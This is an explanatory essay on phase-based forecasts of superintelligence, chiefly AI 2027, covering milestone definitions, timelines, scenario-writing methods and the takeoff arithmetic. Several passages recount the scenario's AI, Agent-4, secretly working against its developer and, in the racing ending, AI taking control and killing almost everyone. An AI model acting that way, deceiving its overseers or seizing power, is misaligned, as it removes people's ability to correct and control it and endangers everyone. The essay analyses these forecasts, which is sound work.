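# Forecasting the transition to superintelligence by phases, and what survives when the dates slip

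## What does a phase-based forecast claim?

A phase-based forecast of superintelligence divides the path from present AI systems to ones far more capable than any human into stages, each of which begins and ends with a defined event. A typical sequence starts with AI that can do all the programming at an AI company, followed by AI that can do all of the company's research, and then AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The stages are connected because AI is built through programming and research, so forecasters expect better systems to arrive faster once AI does that work.

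The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company named OpenBrain, with numerical forecasts in the margins and in several supplements.

A phase is the period between two events, called milestones. The definition of a milestone can move its forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites an expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The same survey has a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that employers use the machines.

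*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the supplements, accordingly defines its milestones in detail. A system counts as a superhuman coder only if the company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of research. Artificial superintelligence is AI whose lead over the best human professional, at every cognitive task, is twice that professional's lead over the median one. The same group's later *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and starts from an "automated coder", meaning the full automation of coding.

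A timeline forecasts the calendar dates of the milestones. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, and its speed is how long that period lasts. In the story it lasts nine months, from March to December 2027. Two people can agree on when takeoff starts but disagree widely about how long it lasts.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. OpenBrain writes a document setting out the goals and rules it wants its systems to follow and trains them on it, but its researchers can't check whether the training has worked. By September 2027 the training has failed, and OpenBrain's best system is secretly working against the company.

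### Five claims in one forecast

Someone who publishes a forecast like this can be making five claims: that certain events will happen, that they will happen in a certain order, that certain lengths of time will separate them, that they will fall on certain dates, and that history will take a particular path at each branch point, where more than one is possible. The branch point in the story comes in October 2027, when a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to race on with the suspect system or slow down. The AI eventually kills almost everyone if they race, and people stay in control if they slow down. The authors first wrote the racing version, which seemed most plausible to them.

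Three milestones are enough to show that some of the claims can be true while others are false. The first row of the table gives dates from the racing version of the story, and the other rows use invented dates.

| | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scenario | Mar 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
| Late start | Mar 2031 | Aug 2031 | Dec 2031 |
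| Slow finish | Mar 2027 | Mar 2030 | 2045 |
| Stall | Mar 2027 | Aug 2027 | Never |

With the late start, every date is wrong by four years, but both gaps are right to the month. The slow finish is nearly the reverse. A forecaster who had predicted March 2027 would be right about that date, but her estimate of nine months to superintelligence would be too short by a factor of more than twenty. In the stall, two dates and the first gap are right, but the final event never happens. None of the rows determines which branch occurs. A late start could still be followed by a race or a slowdown, with AI that is aligned or AI that isn't.

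A forecast that dates every phase also implies the gaps between phases, and the gaps imply their order. The dates are therefore the claims most likely to be wrong, and a wrong date does not by itself prove a wrong gap or a wrong order. The AI Futures Project had much less confidence in the length of the phases than its month-by-month account suggests. It thought the progress it assigned to 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster, and so take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

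Credit for the order of the phases also depends on whether another order was possible. A superhuman coder does the coding part of a researcher's job, so, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, it cannot come after a machine that does the whole job, though they give a 15% chance that the two arrive together. This order follows from the definitions, so a forecaster deserves no credit for getting it right. Other orderings in the story could turn out to be wrong. For example, China steals OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, in February 2027, a month before the superhuman coder appears. It is easy to imagine the theft coming later, or not at all.

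### Forecasts with a condition

In the supplement on takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Given that assumption, their median dates are July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence, which is four months later than in the story.

A forecast of this form is a conditional forecast, and the number behind it is a conditional probability: the chance of one thing given another. To get it, one divides the chance that both happen by the chance of the condition:

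P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance that this will happen and superintelligence will follow within a year of the coder's arrival. Her probability of a one-year takeoff, given a superhuman coder by the end of 2030, is then 20/40, or 50%. If 2030 ends without a superhuman coder, her 40% estimate looks somewhat worse, but her 50% estimate remains untested.

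Sarma and colleagues would like more conditional forecasts because an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

### The most likely year is not the middle one

Dates cause a confusion of their own, because a forecaster can sum up the same beliefs with different years. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median is the date by which she gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. In a symmetrical distribution the two coincide, but forecasts of new technology are rarely symmetrical, since an event can come only so early and can be late by any amount. Here is a made-up example for one milestone:

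| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 78% |
| Later or never | 22% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, and the median is 2029, the year the running total passes 50%. The forecaster can consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 72% chance the event won't have happened by the end of it. If 2027 ends without the event, the first two rows drop out and the others scale up to total 100%. The median then moves to 2032 (if the 18% is spread evenly over its five years), even though the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

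*AI 2027* was updated in November 2025 with a note explaining that 2027 had been its team's modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder as 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

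Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the burst of AI-driven AI progress at the centre of the story, was 2027 when the project began and had slipped to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four futures out of five.

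That is a reasonable thing to write, but a title with a year in it conveys it poorly. When the team published new medians some months later, several newspapers compared them with the old mode and so reported a bigger change of mind than there had been. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* fairly objects to this, but concedes that the team had not made its old medians easy to find.

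### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

Strictly speaking, a forecast assigns probabilities to outcomes, a scenario follows one possible path in detail, and a plan is a path that somebody recommends. People use the words loosely, and the most famous document in the field is a scenario that its authors also mean as a forecast. When the interviewer Jasmine Sun raised the complaint that it was just science fiction, Kokotajlo replied that the content was the team's best guess at what would happen.

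A best guess with that much detail is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team tried to pick the most likely option on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, but then had to fill in details it knew were unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems end up with in the story. One such detail turning out wrong is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. The later chapters are also far more speculative than the early ones. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027, just after the superhuman coder arrives, as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

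Other organisations write scenarios that are not meant as predictions. The British government's foresight report *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five "plausible and stretching" futures that officials can use to test their assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls its own AI scenarios "not predictive". A late milestone does not discredit such scenarios, because nobody offered them as a guide to timing.

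Some scenarios are plans. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the group's next large scenario after its 2027 one, describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, calls it a wish list. If no government has done any of this by 2040, that won't make the plan false. But the plan also includes a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 unless the two governments take decisive action, and that conditional forecast can be wrong.

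The slowdown ending of the earlier scenario describes what could happen if things turn out well, and is not a plan. The AI Futures Project wrote it by starting from the scenario's branch point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The project does not endorse many of the choices the characters make.

### If the first date moves

If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the date in the story is wrong, but the estimated lengths of the later phases could still be right. If an obstacle peculiar to coding caused the delay, nine months might still be a fair estimate of the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence. If AI research is harder than the forecasters thought, the later phases will probably take longer too. The conditional forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland does not distinguish between these cases, because its condition specifies the month. Strictly, it applies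 only to a takeoff that begins in March 2027, not to one that begins in 2032.

The opposite worry is that a forecaster who dismisses every delay is no longer claiming anything. One belief the AI Futures Project says it has held throughout is that people will eventually build both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans), and might do so soon. No missed date could refute that belief. The timeline by Lifland and Jurkovic also assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. It is sensible to state these assumptions, but each provides another way to explain a missed date.

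A delay-tolerant forecast can still be wrong about the gaps between phases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval for the superhuman AI researcher that runs from the same month as the superhuman coder to one year later. If they let that interval shift with the start date, three years of superhuman coding without a superhuman researcher would count heavily against their forecast, whether the coding began in 2027 or in 2034. Their interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, partly because they assume no growth in training compute. Almost any arrival date this century would fall inside it.

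## How are scenarios of the road to superintelligence written?

Military planners and oil executives used scenarios long before anyone wrote them about AI. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American think tank RAND, used them to make military planners imagine how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. Pierre Wack developed the method at Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team showed Shell's managers a future in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped. After the embargo of October 1973, the price roughly quadrupled, and Shell gained a reputation for foresight. But Wack had presented the scenario as one of several possible futures, not as a prediction, and hoped managers would make decisions that could work in more than one of them.

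Some AI strategists have adopted the method for the same reason. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, holds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. It therefore recommends judging a strategy by how well it would do across several plausible futures.

Wack thought one could know part of the future. He separated uncertainties from "predetermined elements", the consequences of events that have already happened. His example was heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Once the rain has fallen, one can say which towns downstream will flood, in what order and roughly how many days apart, even though nobody could have predicted the date of the rain. People who forecast superintelligence by phases make a similar claim about what follows the automation of coding. Their claim is much less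 secure because nobody has yet seen AI research automate itself, whereas the Ganges has flooded many times.

### Writing forwards

Planners who write several scenarios don't have to say which one will happen. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to predict what would happen. He complained that most authors start from a known ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point.

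*What 2026 looks like* gives a history of 2022, assumes that all of it happened, gives a history of 2023 on that basis, and continues in the same way to 2026. Each year is therefore a forecast conditional on the whole story so far. The aim was a trajectory for which the author knew of no alternative that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible.

The post grew out of a workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. In Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalled that some participants, including him, started their scenarios in the present and attached dates to events, while many others made up a character and described a day in her life in 2035, including her AI husband. Such a story may be good, but its author doesn't have to explain how the world got from 2034 to 2035.

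A writer who works forward in time has to explain how each step follows from earlier ones. If an AI system is running a company in the 2028 chapter, somebody must have given it the job in an earlier chapter. The method therefore fixes an order of events. It also gives every event a date, even if the writer has no view on when it would happen, because each chapter covers a particular period.

Mistakes accumulate, because whatever the writer gets wrong about 2026 becomes a premise of 2028. In the last chapters, the writer must also guess what systems cleverer than any human would do. The AI Futures Project compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Kokotajlo had meant to continue his 2021 story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he published nothing about the years after 2026. He later explained that AI systems took over in his unfinished draft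 of 2027, and that he had found this part difficult to write.

### The making of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* uses the same method but took far more work. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that the 2021 post took him two months at half-time, while the later scenario took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security.

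The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then discarded that version and repeated the process. The draft that became the published text dates from December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it.

For 2025 and 2026, the writers relied heavily on extending straight trend lines for computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. Those lines are a poorer guide once AI systems do much of the research. When the writers reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to run war games, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. They held about 25 of these exercises. They considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but instead wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games.

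The political predictions were closer to guesswork. In an early draft, California passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that later failed in reality. The published version has no meaningful regulation. The team avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it.

The resulting story follows a series of AI systems, each of which helps build the next. The team measures their effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as human researchers alone would make in a week and a half.

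| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast programmer that needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, its copies organised like a company | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |

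In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the team equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress only quadruples, because experiments still need chips and choosing which ones to run still takes a skill that researchers call research taste. OpenBrain therefore uses Agent-3 to build training exercises that teach this skill. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about fifty times human thinking speed. A superintelligent AI researcher follows in November and general superintelligence in December.

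Governments react late. China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, and the White House grasps what is happening only in August 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier is already 25. In October, a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, which leads the committee to vote on whether to slow down. If it votes to race, AI systems direct a boom in robots and factories in 2028 and control practically everything by 2030.

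### Which came first, the numbers or the story?

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes a messier process than calculating the dates and then writing a story to fit them. The AI 2027 team made its forecasts of computing power early and put them more or less straight into the text, where they were easy to adjust later. The supplement on AI goals began as a list of hypotheses, from which the writers picked the one they thought most likely.

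The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. The takeoff forecast helped the team decide how far apart to place the automation of coding, the automation of research and superintelligence. But the team mostly used the two documents to explain its reasoning, not to generate the plot. Moving events to 2028 or 2029, or doubling or halving the speed of takeoff, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes, even after Kokotajlo's median had moved later.

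The rewriting would have been laborious because a forward-written story, unlike a spreadsheet, can't be updated just by changing a date. A year's delay alters how many chips OpenBrain owns when takeoff begins, how far China has caught up and how near the next election is, and each of those affects what people do next.

The spacing of the milestones is more likely than the year in the title to reflect the team's considered view. But this is not certain, since revising the story to have a slower takeoff would have been just as tedious as changing the year, and the story's takeoff is somewhat shorter than the supplement's median.

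The reviewer in *Inference Magazine*'s *Review: AI 2027* questioned whether the team wrote the scenario forwards, and thought it read "more like a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen" than like a sound middle-of-the-road forecast. The AI Futures Project, however, says on its front page that it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending.

There is no reason to doubt that this was the intent, but people rewriting a story already know how the first version ended. This team also started with a lead author whose median forecast was 2027 and finished with a story set in 2027. Beliefs about the ending affect which next step looks natural, even to a writer who is honestly taking one step at a time. The ending therefore adds little evidence beyond what the writers already believed. Writing a scenario can still reveal a step that nobody can make plausible.

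### Too many quiet months

Lifland raised a subtler difficulty with writing one period at a time. Suppose that some dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out this month, and next month, and every month after that. But if the chance is the same each month and the months are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in two years is

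1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 0.52

So the event is slightly more likely than not to happen, but the writer leaves it out of the story even though they judged each month correctly.

The distortion gets much worse with more possible events. Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening per month. The probability that none happens in a given month is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so a quiet month is still the best single guess, and the writer produces 24 of them in a row. The probability of that is 0.97^240, about 1 in 1,500, and the expected number of events over the two years is about seven. Real history would almost certainly be more eventful than the story, even though no individual month of the story would look wrong.

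One remedy is to sample events in proportion to their chances, as if by rolling dice, so that the story contains a realistic number of shocks. Lifland said on AXRP that his team probably should have done more of this. The drawback is that any particular shock will be improbable, and critics will ask why the scenario includes something so odd. Such a scenario should contain about the right number of surprises, but most of the ones it describes won't happen.

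Leaving surprises out of a scenario affects its dates as well as its drama. An unexpected breakthrough would speed AI up, while a war, a failed training run or a court order would slow it down. If the delays outweigh the breakthroughs, a scenario without surprises will have dates that are too early, even if its author has judged each month fairly.

*AI 2027* attracted this criticism. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, grants that the forecast is possible but argues that nearly everything would have to go right. AI systems would need to speed up their own development enormously and become good at all kinds of work while still inside the laboratory, with little time to learn from use in the world. Human researchers would have to start the process without much AI help. Surprises usually slow an efficient plan down, and the essay also cites the planning fallacy,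 the tendency of people to underestimate how long a project will take even when they have done similar ones before.

The essay's best illustration is a car park that Waymo, the self-driving car company, rented beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco so that idle cars could wait there at night. The cars crowded in and began honking at one another. Waymo evidently hadn't foreseen this, and no scenario writer would have either. The essay acknowledges that the numerical model behind *AI 2027* includes allowances for unexpected delay, which may or may not be big enough. A statistical model can account for a delay of unknown cause by widening its range, but such a delay has no natural place in a month-by-month narrative.

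### Assuming the date

A writer can also avoid forecasting when transformative AI will arrive by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed this approach in 2022 and called it nearcasting. The nearcaster asks what people should do about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, under that assumption. In one nearcast, Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma that believes it can build such a system within a year, and works through how Magma might try to align it with methods that were already foreseeable.

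He could assume that a company was a year away from transformative AI without believing this of any real company. The assumption lets him discuss actual training methods and existing governments instead of guessing at those of 2045. It is also most useful if people have the least time to prepare. If the year passes without transformative AI, that does not prove the nearcast wrong, and someone can write another based on the conditions at that time.

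A nearcast, however, gives no indication of when to expect anything. It also becomes outdated, because the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the less the world will resemble the one Karnofsky assumed, and advice about Magma's choices may no longer fit any real company.

### Sets of scenarios

Governments and policy institutes usually write several scenarios at once, in Wack's tradition, and typically build them by combining uncertainties. For the first version of *AI Scenarios 2030*, made in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, British officials chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They then removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

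The June 2026 version adds the displacement of workers as a sixth uncertainty. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios, continues in two others and takes off in the last, where AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The officials give no likelihoods. They also leave out any response by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. The scenarios focus on outcomes in 2030 rather than the individual advances that lead to them, so they provide little information about the order of milestones or the time between them.

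The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre discarded many that contained pairs or triplets of incompatible answers, then grouped the rest into about ten types. The published version, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer dominates. Each lists its assumptions, which makes it easier to work out why if it turns out wrong. "Plateau", for instance, assumes that developers run out of good training data and can't make enough of their own.

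These sets can contain implicit forecasts. CFG excluded every combination in which the American and Chinese governments both launch huge AI projects before AI can speed up research threefold, reasoning that neither would make AI such a priority without that speed-up. This claim about the order of events is contestable. In *AI 2027*, China joins the race in mid-2026, some months before any system reaches a threefold speed-up.

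Readers also can't judge how likely a kind of scenario is by counting the scenarios of that kind. CFG's mix of good and bad endings reflects its priorities. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said this was because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures were unlikely.

The three approaches give up different things:

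| Method | What the writer fixes | What the writer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Forward writing | An order of events, with a date for each | Protection from early mistakes, which carry into every later chapter |
| Nearcasting | The date, which is soon, and surroundings like today's | Any forecast of timing, and relevance if the wait is long |
| Scenario sets | A range of end states, often for one year | Probabilities, and often the order and spacing of milestones |

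In practice, writers mix these methods. CFG chose its end states by combining factors, then wrote a dated story for each. The *AI 2027* team wrote its racing version forwards, but already had the outcome in mind when it looked for a hopeful alternative.

### The argument over detail

Kokotajlo's main argument for writing at this level of detail is that it makes the writer think of things they would otherwise miss. While working through the years for his 2021 post, he had to ask how chatbots would reply when everyone started asking them about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to be bland and that customers would then demand more personality. In a private scenario he wrote at OpenAI, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have an interest in calling for regulation. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals call for regulation in July 2027.

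His favourite example came from a war game in which a player proposed that the AI systems build a reliable lie detector. This greatly improved the prospects for a treaty between the United States and China, because each could question the other's entire leadership every day about cheating. It also let the president test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Such possibilities can be worth knowing about even if they are unlikely, and someone who had only estimated the probability of a treaty would probably never have thought of the lie detector.

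A detailed scenario can also expose bad plans. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. Writing down what each government and company does in turn makes it harder to overlook a step that requires someone to act against their own interests. The project's team spent a while trying to write a hopeful ending that allowed more than a few months for alignment, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

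Critics worry about how detail affects readers. In her introduction to the interview, Sun lists their objections: that the scenario hides how much people can still influence events, that it uses its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable, and that forecasts of this kind blur evidence with advocacy. The pseudonymous critic titotal argued that errors in the underlying model made the appearance of certainty dangerous. Sun herself doubts many of the predictions but likes the format, partly because publishing dates that anyone can check takes courage.

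The worry about false certainty seems largely right. The authors put their warnings about the later chapters in separate notes, while the story describes OpenBrain in late 2027 in the same matter-of-fact present tense as the data centres of 2025. A reader can't tell from the prose which sentences rest on years of data and which the authors added to fill a gap. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small", and that he expects only broad similarities.

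Sun also asked whether such stories might help cause what they describe, either by giving engineers ideas or by ending up in the text on which companies train their models. Kokotajlo thought a company whose AI would seize power because it had read about doing so was in trouble anyway. He compared it to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket, where people should remove the raccoons but still not board the rocket.

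To counter the appearance of certainty, he wants more people to write more scenarios, so that readers see a branching tree of futures and not a single path. The team held a contest to encourage this, and it drew about 15 entries. He said most were of very low quality, and Lifland told AXRP that he too was disappointed by how little good work had built on the original.

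## How is the time between milestones estimated?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have no past takeoffs to measure, so they estimate how many years human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI. They then divide those years by the progress multiplier to get the length of the phase.

The human-only estimate is for a hypothetical company with a fixed research staff and a fixed stock of chips. All its progress has to come from software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. The estimate focuses on software because a company can start using a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

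Their calculation also uses a milestone that the story mentions only in passing, the superintelligent AI researcher. This AI's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. They count leads in multiples, so doubling a lead means squaring the multiple. If the best researcher is three times as productive as the median, the AI has to be nine times as productive as the best.

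| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier at the start | Multiplier at the end | Published length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of zero) | 5 | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 2,000 | 0.16 years |

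The times are medians. Together they amount to 118 years of human research, which the company gets through in less than one.

### From human years to months

With four years of human work to do, a constant multiplier of 5 would give 0.8 years and a constant multiplier of 25 would give 0.16. The answer lies somewhere in between, because the multiplier rises as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland make it rise exponentially. Suppose that it grows by the same percentage with each equal slice of the work. If H is the human-only time, and a and b are the multipliers at the two ends of the gap, then after a share x of the work the multiplier is

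a × (b/a)^x

A small slice of the work, dx, would take humans H·dx years. With AI it takes that long divided by the current multiplier. Adding up the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

t = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

The estimated gap between coder and researcher is (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years. The later gaps come to 0.30 and 0.16 years, which match the published figures. The published figure for the coder-to-researcher gap is lower, at 0.3 years, because it includes a 15% chance that the gap doesn't exist, which reduces the overall median to about a third of a year.

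Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they interpolate the multiplier "over time", which could also mean that it rises steadily with calendar time. If so, the gaps would be 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years, and the last two would not match their results. The team's code for its companion timelines model also ties the speed-up to the share of the work completed.

The early work in each gap takes the most time because the multiplier is lowest then. The first half of the work between coder and researcher takes about 69% of the time, so the estimate depends more on the starting multiplier, a, than on the final one, b. If a superhuman coder sped research up by 2.5 times instead of 5, the gap would be 57% longer, while doubling b would shorten it by only about 21%.

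The three results add up to 0.86 years, which would put superintelligence in January 2028. The published median is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder, because the medians of lopsided distributions don't add up to the median of the total. Each gap could be slightly shorter than its median or far longer, and one long gap is enough to make a simulated takeoff slow overall.

### Where the human years come from

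The four-year estimate comes from a list of reasons why a superhuman coder might not yet be a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that the AI only needs new training exercises, which human engineers could build in about two years and which would take no more computing power than those for coding. They give a 30% chance that the exercises would take far more computing power, perhaps because the AI has to practise running large research projects. In that case, they expect the company to need about five years to make training efficient enough. They give another 30% chance that a scientific idea is missing, such as a way to learn from much less data, and expect finding it to take about five years too. They expect years rather than decades because researchers on game-playing AI overcame comparable barriers in about a decade.

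They calculate the 19 years from an assumption about diminishing returns, that each doubling of all the research ever done improves AI researchers by the same factor. They suppose that the field has accumulated ten years' worth of research when AI matches the company's median researcher, and that humans would need five more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. The total then rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next jump is twice as large by definition, so it needs that factor twice over:

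15 × 1.5² = 33.75

Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 18.75, or about 19.

The five years in this calculation are a judgment, with an 80% interval from 1 to 25. Putting 1 into the formula gives 2.3 years for the next gap, and putting in 25 gives 394, close to the published interval of 2.3 to 380. A 25-fold uncertainty about one step has become a 165-fold uncertainty about the next. (One of their tables gives an upper end of 56 calendar years for this gap. That looks like a slip for 5.6, since 380 years of human work comes to about six at these speeds, and their own range of dates ends in 2034.)

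The step to general superintelligence uses the same formula, with a median of one and a half more jumps and a range from 0.3 to 7.5. The 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, but keep it because progress on a fixed stock of chips might slow dramatically. Even with multipliers of 250 to 2,000, a million years of human research would take almost 1,700 years. As a result, the forecast has a median of about one year but an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

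### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding itself about 100 times faster. To estimate the much smaller effect on research as a whole, they list what a company could do with almost unlimited coding labour:

- put most of its chips on whichever project is most urgent (1.5 to 3 times faster);
- run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2);
- catch bugs early and stop failing runs (1.2 to 2);
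- test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5).

The product is 5.8 after a small deduction for the blind spots that copies of one system share. They settle on 5 and call it "just a guess".

The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and used surveys instead, but they kept the method's multiplier of 5 for the coder. They acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to lower the 5.

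One of the surveys was an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on computing. A staff that thinks thirty times faster has only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. They extended the 40% figure to that case and got 22% of full efficiency, which makes the staff about seven times faster overall. (The formula they give comes to 26%, or nearly eight times faster.) They multiplied the sevenfold speed-up by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave a 26-fold speed-up.

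For a more direct answer, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined having thirty copies of every colleague, each working thirty times as fast. On average, they answered that AI progress would be about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all progress, about half of which comes from more computing power, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality to get 24.

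They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but both use the same factor of 2.5. It comes from eight of their friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The friends' median answer was that a company full of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one full of median researchers, and 2.5 is the square root of 6.25. The same eight people put the effect of better research taste alone at a factor of 3.25. Squaring this gives the tenfold rise from 25 to 250, and the 2,000 is a further extrapolation.

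The simulation leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper gives a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for the figure of 26. If a superhuman AI researcher multiplied progress by 8, and the later multipliers shrank in proportion, the formula would give a takeoff of about two years. At 139, it would give less than four months.

In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there isn't enough evidence to avoid it. That is a fair reason to guess, but the exact-looking medians are no more reliable than a few small polls and two people's sense of what is plausible.

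### Objections and other people's estimates

A common objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, such as collecting data from people, then research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit holds only if researchers keep doing the same things. An AI that chose much better experiments would learn more from each one, even if each took just as long to set up and run.

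This reply is right in principle, but it depends on there being a lot of room to get better at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually be at least a thousand times better at this than the best humans, mainly because the best researchers seem to be far ahead of the good ones, with no sign of a limit. They compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

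Other critics think computing power matters much more than clever researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer by citing their survey and the very high pay of top researchers at AI companies. The pay shows that talent is valuable when a few thousand people share the chips. It is weaker evidence about the value of talent at a company where hundreds of thousands of AI systems have to share the same hardware for their experiments.

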